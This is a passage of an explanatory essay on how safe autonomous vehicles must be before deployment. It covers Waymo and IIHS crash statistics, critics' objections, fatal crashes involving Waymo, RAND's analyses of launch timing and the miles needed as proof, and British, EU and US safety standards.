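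They judged 159 of the 736 to be reportable or possibly reportable, and 64 of those involved a Waymo with no human driver. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) summarises the result as a crash rate 68 percent below that of human drivers in the same areas. The last column below turns the rates into safety factors, though for crashes, not deaths:

| | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Safety factor |
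|---|---|---|---|---|
| All areas | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 3.2 |
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 4.2 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 1.5 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 3.5 |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 1.0 |
| Injury crashes, all areas | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 5.3 |

The authors thought the Waymo vehicle was not the main contributor in 54 of the 64 crashes. On injuries, the fleet already reaches the safety factor of four to five that Liu and his colleagues derived from their surveys.

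These figures depend heavily on how the authors read the reports. Counting only the 25 of 64 Waymo crashes that were clearly reportable would put Waymo's rate about 88 percent below the human rate, while counting all 372 driverless incidents, including trivial scrapes, would put it about 83 percent above. The authors chose to include the doubtful cases, which raises Waymo's rate, so the true difference is probably at least as large as the one they report.

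Other limits of the study favour Waymo. It excludes freeways, and Waymo supplied its own mileage. Nearly half of the Waymos in these crashes were empty, so they carried fewer people who could be hurt. Teoh and colleagues also warn that the result may not apply to other companies or to cities where Waymo does not yet operate.

The study also provides almost no evidence about the risk of death. Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in 50 million miles, but human drivers in the same areas had only about one every 45 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have about a one in three chance of having none in 50 million miles.

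Waymo's own comparison, which covers 271 million miles, is more favorable to its cars. They had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, 95 percent fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, and 93 percent fewer that injured pedestrians. The pedestrian figure is reassuring for anyone worried that robotaxis protect their passengers at the expense of people on foot. But these results depend heavily on the human baseline. Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, about five times the 1.27 estimated by Teoh and colleagues. Both estimates rest on defensible choices. Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive, while the IIHS figure includes Oakland and other surrounding areas.

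### The critics

Several researchers told Zipper in January 2026 that Waymo's safety was unproven. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, said he had not seen an unbiased, transparent analysis. The IIHS study has since partly addressed that objection. He added that Waymo's cars mostly drove on streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less, and he doubted that a safety record built up under old software is a good guide to how new software will perform. Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University agreed, and wanted companies to start their safety record over after each major update. That seems too strict, since a company that improved its software every few months could never build up a record, but the school bus failures show why he worries. Missy Cummings of George Mason University wanted to know how often remote staff step in to help the cars.

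Matthew Raifman, a traffic safety researcher at Berkeley, claimed that Waymo had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, or one death per 63.5 million miles, against one per 80 million for American drivers. By that measure Waymo is more dangerous. However, when two human drivers are in a fatal crash, the national figure counts one death against the miles of both, while a fatal crash between a human driver and a Waymo counts in full against Waymo's miles alone. A fairer comparison is with the human rate in the IIHS data of one fatal crash involvement per 45 million miles, and Waymo does slightly better than that. Two crashes are too few to support either conclusion, and Waymo's head of safety research, Trent Victor, accepts that the company cannot yet draw statistical conclusions about deaths alone.

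Zipper's own objection applies even if the cars are safe. Cheap and pleasant robotaxis may lead people to travel more, and the vehicles also drive around empty. If robotaxis were twice as safe per mile but total driving doubled, just as many people would die.

### Deaths in crashes involving a Waymo

At least three people had died in crashes involving a Waymo by August 2026. In the first, in San Francisco on January 19, 2025, a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, according to the incident tracker Humanoid Liability. The crash killed a 27-year-old man, and police arrested the Tesla's driver. In the second, in Tempe that September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and another vehicle then hit him. Zipper says Waymo was not directly responsible for either crash.

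The third death, in Dallas on August 7, 2026, closely resembled the Cruise crash. FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo* reports that a man was crossing the street outside a crosswalk when an SUV hit him and pushed him into a Waymo coming the other way. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, adds that the Waymo had detected him from about 150 feet away and slowed from 24 mph to about 5 mph before he struck its side. The Waymo stopped at once. Police said nobody was at fault, although the SUV had been going 35 mph in a 30 mph zone.

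In both crashes a human driver knocked a pedestrian into a robotaxi. Cruise lost its permits even though the woman in San Francisco survived, and Waymo faced nothing comparable after the man in Dallas died, so the severity of the harm alone does not explain the reaction. The differences were that the Waymo did not make the injury worse by driving on, and that the company quickly gave police and the public its data on speed and distance. Alvarez quotes the autonomous vehicle veteran Brad Templeton, who similarly says that Cruise's handling of the aftermath helped bring the company down.

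### "I think that society will"

None of these deaths shows how people would respond if a Waymo were to blame for one. A journalist asked Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, about this at TechCrunch Disrupt in October 2025. The Independent's *Waymo co-CEO says society will accept a death*, citing SFGATE, quotes her answer as "I think that society will". She added that companies should have to meet a high enough safety standard, and that people at Waymo talk about when a fatal crash will happen, not whether.

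Pratt and Mawakana were talking about different machines, although her view sounds like the opposite of his. Pratt's doubts were about safety factors of 1 and 2, while Mawakana runs a fleet that she says has 13 times fewer serious injury crashes. Both could be correct if the public's threshold lies between those levels, though Mawakana has an obvious interest in being right. In an interview that McDowell (2026) published in August, she rejected the phrase "safe enough", saying "I think safe enough isn't good enough". She argued that Waymo's results had changed the question to whether saving lives is urgent.

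In early 2025, AAA found that 61 percent of American drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle. That was about the same as before the Uber crash, though the figure had risen and fallen in between. Self-driving service is nonetheless growing fast in the United States, which suggests that Pratt was closer to right about how people feel than about what they would tolerate.

### Toyota's agreement with Waymo

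Under an agreement it announced on October 30, 2026, Toyota will build a version of its electric bZ4X for Waymo. Workers at its Takaoka plant in Japan will assemble the cars and install Waymo's hardware. After the first tests in Japan in 2027, the companies plan to take the cars to Britain and other markets. They are also still exploring autonomous driving for privately owned Toyotas, a subject of their preliminary agreement in April 2025.

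In 2018 Toyota stopped its own tests because of another company's crash, and in 2021 its president thought self-driving cars were not yet feasible on ordinary roads. Toyota is now willing to put its cars on those roads without drivers, and it presents this as a way to reduce accidents. Its commitment is limited because both the software and the service are Waymo's. Toyota has decided that Waymo's system is good enough to build cars for, which is an easier decision than taking responsibility for its own system. Hiroki Nakajima, an executive vice president, spoke for Toyota in the announcement. It does not mention Pratt, so it is not evidence that he has changed his mind.

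## Choosing and proving a safety standard for deployment

Waymo has grown without any American law specifying how safe its cars must be. At the House hearing in February 2017, Pratt asked policymakers to settle that question, and Nidhi Kalra of RAND explained why that would be difficult. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee transcript, she said there was no practical way to prove a car safe before the public used it and no agreement on how safe it should be, so nobody knew which tests to set or "what should constitute a passing grade".

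In her written testimony, *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2017), Kalra reviewed the obvious tests. A road test like the one human learners take can show that a car has basic driving skills, but not that it will cope with everything it might meet. Existing engineering standards for car electronics assume that a human driver can correct a fault and that engineers can specify the system's inputs in advance, which is hardly possible with a stream of camera and sensor data.

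She proposed thresholds that rise in stages. A demonstration project in a controlled area might need to meet only a low threshold, and sale to the public would need a much higher one, much as a new drug goes through larger and stricter trials. This makes Pratt's question easier, because a regulator doesn't have to choose one permanent safety factor at the start. Kalra also gave a reason to think strict government rules can help an industry. In the 1920s American commercial aviation had one death per 13,500 miles, while the government's own Air Mail Service, with its strict safety programme, had one per 789,000. The airlines then asked to be regulated.

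### Pratt's proposals and the dispute over disengagements

Pratt wanted one federal standard that would set the performance a car must reach and let companies decide how to reach it. He feared that under separate state rules, a car might pass in one state and fail in another. States were already considering their own rules, and Lyft's witness counted nearly 60 bills in more than 20 states since the start of the year.

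He also said that millions of miles on real roads were necessary but probably not enough, especially if the roads were easy, so developers would need billions of miles in simulation. He wanted regulators to treat those miles as equivalent to real ones if there was good evidence that the simulation was valid. That evidence is hard to get for fatal crashes, which matter most, because engineers have to compare the simulator with real fatal crashes, and a test fleet has very few of them. Kalra wanted independent experts to validate any such method, which seems the least a regulator should require when the same company wrote both the software and the simulator.

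Pratt's example of a bad rule came from California, which required companies to report disengagements, the events in which a test car's automation fails or is switched off and a human takes over, and published the figures. Pratt said this created "a perverse incentive" for companies to improve their figures by testing on easy roads. Michael Ableson of General Motors disagreed, saying that his company was testing in a very difficult environment and making its data public anyway.

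The distortion could be large. If a car disengages once every 1,000 miles in the suburbs and once every 100 miles downtown, a company that drives 9,000 suburban miles and 1,000 downtown miles will report 19 disengagements. If it splits the same 10,000 miles evenly, it will report 55, and the same car will look almost three times worse. Ableson's answer shows only that a company can resist the temptation, and Pratt was right about the measure. Kalra also objected that test drivers may differ in how much risk they accept before they take over. She did cite Google's improvement from one disengagement every 600 miles in late 2014 to one every 2,800 a year later as a sign of progress, and the figures are more useful for that than for comparing companies.

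### The cost of waiting

In November 2017 Kalra and her colleague David Groves published RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, the best-known case against a high bar. It compares allowing the sale of autonomous vehicles when they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. Those levels are safety factors of about 1.1, 4 and 10. The study describes the two higher levels as ones some might consider nearly perfect, yet Liu's survey respondents wanted a factor of roughly 4.

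The calculation behind the study is simple. For each year, it multiplies the miles that humans drive by their death rate, does the same for autonomous vehicles, and compares the total with a future that has no autonomous vehicles. As Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, the user has to supply the assumptions. These include how fast the vehicles spread, how much extra travel they cause, how safe they are at first and later, whether owners can upgrade old ones, and how much safer ordinary cars become. The researchers ran 500 combinations. Two of them appear in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017):

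| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Year of launch | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10 percent better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Time until the vehicles drive 80 percent of US miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In this comparison, waiting led to about 520,000 more deaths. Waiting did not save more lives in the long term in any of the 500 scenarios, and at best it saved about as many.

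This is a strong result, but it depends on how quickly the early cars improve. In the early-launch scenario they are 90 percent safer than today's drivers by 2035, five years before the late launch even begins. Kalra and Groves had a good reason to expect fast progress, since a mistake by one car can teach the whole fleet. But the speed is something they put into the model, not something the model found. Nor does a company have to sell cars to everyone to get the experience. Waymo has driven hundreds of millions of miles with a few thousand robotaxis, which is closer to Kalra's staged thresholds than to either column of the table. (Kalra disclosed that her husband co-founded Nuro, a company that develops autonomous vehicles. RAND said this had no influence on the work.)

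### How a backlash could cancel the gains

The model's listed inputs do not include a backlash, although a user could imitate one by slowing the vehicles' adoption. Kalra told RAND that a major backlash against even a relatively safe car "could grind the industry to a halt", potentially causing the greatest loss of life of all. She thought the right time to launch was probably somewhere between when the cars are just better than average and when they are nearly perfect, which is close to Pratt's position.

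Suppose, for illustration, that autonomous vehicles drive a tenth of American miles, on which human drivers would kill 3,500 people a year. Vehicles with a safety factor of 1.1 would save about 318 lives a year, and vehicles with a factor of 2 would save 1,750. If a backlash against the first vehicles delayed the safer ones by a year, the lives lost to the delay would equal those the first vehicles save in about five and a half years.

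Whether to launch early depends on how likely the backlash is. Five years of early driving at a factor of 1.1 would save about 1,590 people, and a three-year delay to the better cars would lead to 5,250 more deaths. Early launch saves lives on balance only if the chance of such a delay is below about 30 percent. If the early driving also brings the better cars forward by one year, the break-even chance rises to about 58 percent. So the backlash Pratt worries about could reverse RAND's result, but only if it is fairly likely, lasts for years and hits the whole industry.

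Cruise's case is the closest thing to a test. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) notes that about a week before the San Francisco crash in 2023, a report credited Cruise's robotaxis with 94 percent fewer at-fault crashes than human ride-hail drivers. Outsiders could not check that figure against full mileage data, and it did not save the company. The backlash stopped Cruise but not its competitors, so the calculation above probably overstates the usual damage. However, the competitor that kept growing was Waymo, whose cars appear to be safer than human drivers by far more than a factor of 1.1. No company is known to have run a large driverless fleet that was only slightly safer than people, so nobody has seen how the public would treat one.

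### How many miles count as proof

A regulator who chose a safety factor would still have to find out whether a car met it. Kalra and her RAND colleague Susan Paddock had worked out what that takes in *Driving to Safety* (2016). If a car has a chance *F* of a fatal failure in any one mile, the number of miles *n* it must drive without one to show this with confidence *C* is

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *F*)

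For 95 percent confidence this is very nearly 3 divided by *F*. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, which gives 275 million miles. The same method gives the other figures below, including those for a fleet that has one death along the way:

| To show that the car | Miles with no death | Miles with one death | Years for 100 test cars with no death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches human drivers | 275 million | 435 million | 12.5 |
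| Has a safety factor of 2 | 550 million | 870 million | 25 |
| Has a safety factor of 5 | 1.4 billion | 2.2 billion | 63 |

The last column is based on Kalra and Paddock's assumption that the cars drive day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. They called driving the required miles an impossible proposition for a company that has to prove its cars safe before releasing them.

These are the easy cases, because they assume almost perfect luck. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that a fleet that really is 20 percent better than human drivers, and has deaths at the expected rate, must drive 11 billion miles to show that it is better. That would take the 100 cars about 500 years. For a car that is 10 percent better, the lowest bar that *The Enemy of Good* considers, the same formula gives about 51 billion miles. RAND's formula therefore implies that nobody could show by test-driving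 before launch that such a car was better than human drivers. But Americans drive 51 billion miles in about six days, so Kalra was right that the evidence would come quickly once the cars were everywhere.

A large safety margin is much easier to detect. If a car really is safer than human drivers by a factor of 2, it would have to drive only about 1.1 billion miles to show that it beats them, though this figure is rough because the formula works poorly with so few deaths. This is a practical argument for a high bar that doesn't depend on emotion, because a regulator who insists on evidence can recognise only cars that are much safer than people.

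Waymo is getting close to the distances in the table. Its cars had driven 271 million miles by June 2026, but at least three people had died in crashes involving them by August. With three deaths, the fleet would need about 711 million miles to show that it matches the national rate. This comparison, like Matthew Raifman's, is unfair to Waymo. The required distance falls to about 350 million miles if the fleet is compared with the local human rate of one fatal crash involvement per 45 million miles. Waymo could reach that distance within months at its recent pace if no one else dies.

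Researchers mostly use less severe crashes to measure safety because they are much more common. Kalra and Paddock found that 3.9 million miles without an injury are enough to show that autonomous vehicles match human drivers' reported injury rate, and 1.6 million miles without a crash are enough for the reported crash rate. Showing a 20 percent improvement over human drivers takes 161 million miles for injuries and 65 million for crashes.

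Using these figures as evidence about deaths means assuming that a car that reduces minor crashes reduces fatal ones by a similar proportion, which could be wrong in either direction. Ableson told the House hearing that more than 30 percent of road deaths involve a drunk driver. Software can't drive drunk, so it may prevent a larger share of deaths than of minor crashes. But it might also avoid minor crashes and fail badly in a rare situation that a person would handle, as Cruise's car did when it drove on with a woman underneath. The IIHS figures for Waymo already differ by severity, with a factor of 3.2 for all reportable crashes and 5.3 for those with injuries, which is encouraging but doesn't establish that the trend extends to deaths.

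The human baseline is uncertain too. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that official figures omit 25 percent of injuries and 60 percent of crashes. The baseline also changes over time. The American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car with half the death rate of 1994 drivers would have had a rate only about 21 percent lower than that of 2013 drivers.

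### What the law requires

Governments have mostly avoided this arithmetic by describing a good driver instead of naming a number.

Britain has gone furthest in setting a legal standard. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles under which autonomous vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers and will make the roads safer overall. British law already holds human drivers to the "careful and competent" standard, as the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes. The Secretary of State for Transport decides whether to authorise a vehicle and must assess the fleet's performance every year.

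The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had considered two other standards. One was a human driver who never causes an at-fault accident, and the other was being safer overall than the average driver, which is the closest to Pratt's wording. In the Department for Transport's consultation document, *Automated vehicles* (2026), the government chose "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, although the Act would let it ask for more. It argued that nobody had defined a higher standard or found a way to measure one, and that requiring one would delay the benefits. It also wanted to match a new United Nations regulation, which requires an automated system to be no less safe than "a competent and careful human driver".

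The draft turns the standard into behaviours that examiners can test, such as controlling the vehicle, anticipating hazards and adapting to road conditions. The Department for Transport reasons that if a vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as such drivers and the roads will become safer. An examiner can infer a lot about a human from an hour of good driving, because people who can handle one junction can generally handle the next. The weak point in the department's reasoning is that software may not generalise in the same way, which is why Kalra said that a road test could not prove safety. The British plan does add monitoring after authorisation, when rare failures are more likely to show up.

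None of this is final. Salisbury (2026), in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*, still described the principles as a draft on November 27, two days after MPs debated the subject. Beyond the Vote (2026), summarising a letter to a parliamentary committee, gives late 2027 as the date for the full framework. In June the department expected the UN regulation, if adopted, to come into force in early 2027.

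The European Union comes closest to setting a numerical standard. Under its 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, manufacturers must show that there is no unreasonable risk. The regulation gives an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though manufacturers may use other measures. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that target is one death per 300 million miles, about a third of the rate for American drivers.

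In the United States, federal safety standards cover a vehicle's equipment, not how well it drives, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA can order a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk. Cars without steering wheels or pedals may need an exemption. Kalra pointed out at the hearing that companies usually request one by arguing that the vehicle is at least as safe as a normal one, but that they had no way to show this. IIHS noted in 2026 that no national rule requires companies to report how far their cars drive.

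California requires permits, and a company that wants to deploy must certify that it has tested its cars and is satisfied that they are safe. The state can suspend the permit if it decides they are not safe, as it did with Cruise.

| | Names a safety factor? | Human baseline | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (draft) | No | Careful and competent driver | Secretary of State for Transport |
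| United Nations regulation | No | Competent and careful driver | National approval authorities |
| European Union | No, but suggests a death rate | Crash data and carefully driven vehicles | National approval authorities |
| US federal law | No | None | The manufacturer, subject to recall by NHTSA |
| California | No | None | The state's motor vehicle department, and its utilities commission for paid rides |

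Pratt asked the US government for a single performance standard. Nearly ten years later, Britain is closer to having one than the United States, and no government has adopted the kind of safety factor he described.

### Why a better average may not be enough

Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer who wanted companies to restart their safety records after major updates, objects to judging cars by an average at all. A fleet could kill fewer people overall while putting a particular group in more danger or driving in a way that would count as negligent for a human driver. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) makes a similar point about cyclists, drawing on the philosopher Patrick Lin.

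A technology that saves lives can still provoke a backlash, as airbags did. Kalra told Congress that early airbags had to inflate with enough force to protect an unbelted adult man, and that this force could kill small women, children and old people. Regulators attributed 291 deaths to airbags between 1990 and 2008. Airbags saved many times that number, but people objected because they saw them as protecting healthy adults at the expense of children and the elderly. The backlash led to better airbags and did not end their use.

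Checking each group separately is the obvious answer, but it makes safety harder to prove. If pedestrians are a fifth of those killed, a fleet must drive about 1.4 billion miles without a pedestrian death to show that it matches human drivers on that measure, five times the distance needed for deaths in general. Regulators will have to rely on pedestrian injury data for a long time.

The point about negligence is harder to address with statistics. A driver who runs a red light and kills someone cannot defend herself by pointing to 20 years of safe driving, and Koopman sees no reason why a company should be able to. Waymo's cars, for example, repeatedly broke a rule that protects children by failing to stop for school buses. The fleet's average stayed excellent, so the company had no reason to fix the problem based on the average alone. The British standard handles this better than a safety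 factor would, because it is based on how a careful driver would have behaved in that situation.

But making Koopman's objection a condition for deployment would lead back to the zero tolerance that Pratt described. Cars in any large fleet will sometimes do something a careful driver would not, and banning the fleet for that reason could cause more deaths than it prevents. Recalls and compensation are a better remedy because they punish the negligent act and leave the safer cars on the road. Volvo's Anders Karrberg told the 2017 hearing that his company would accept liability if its system malfunctioned while the car was driving itself. He thought this was "really not that strange", because carmakers should answer for any system in the car.
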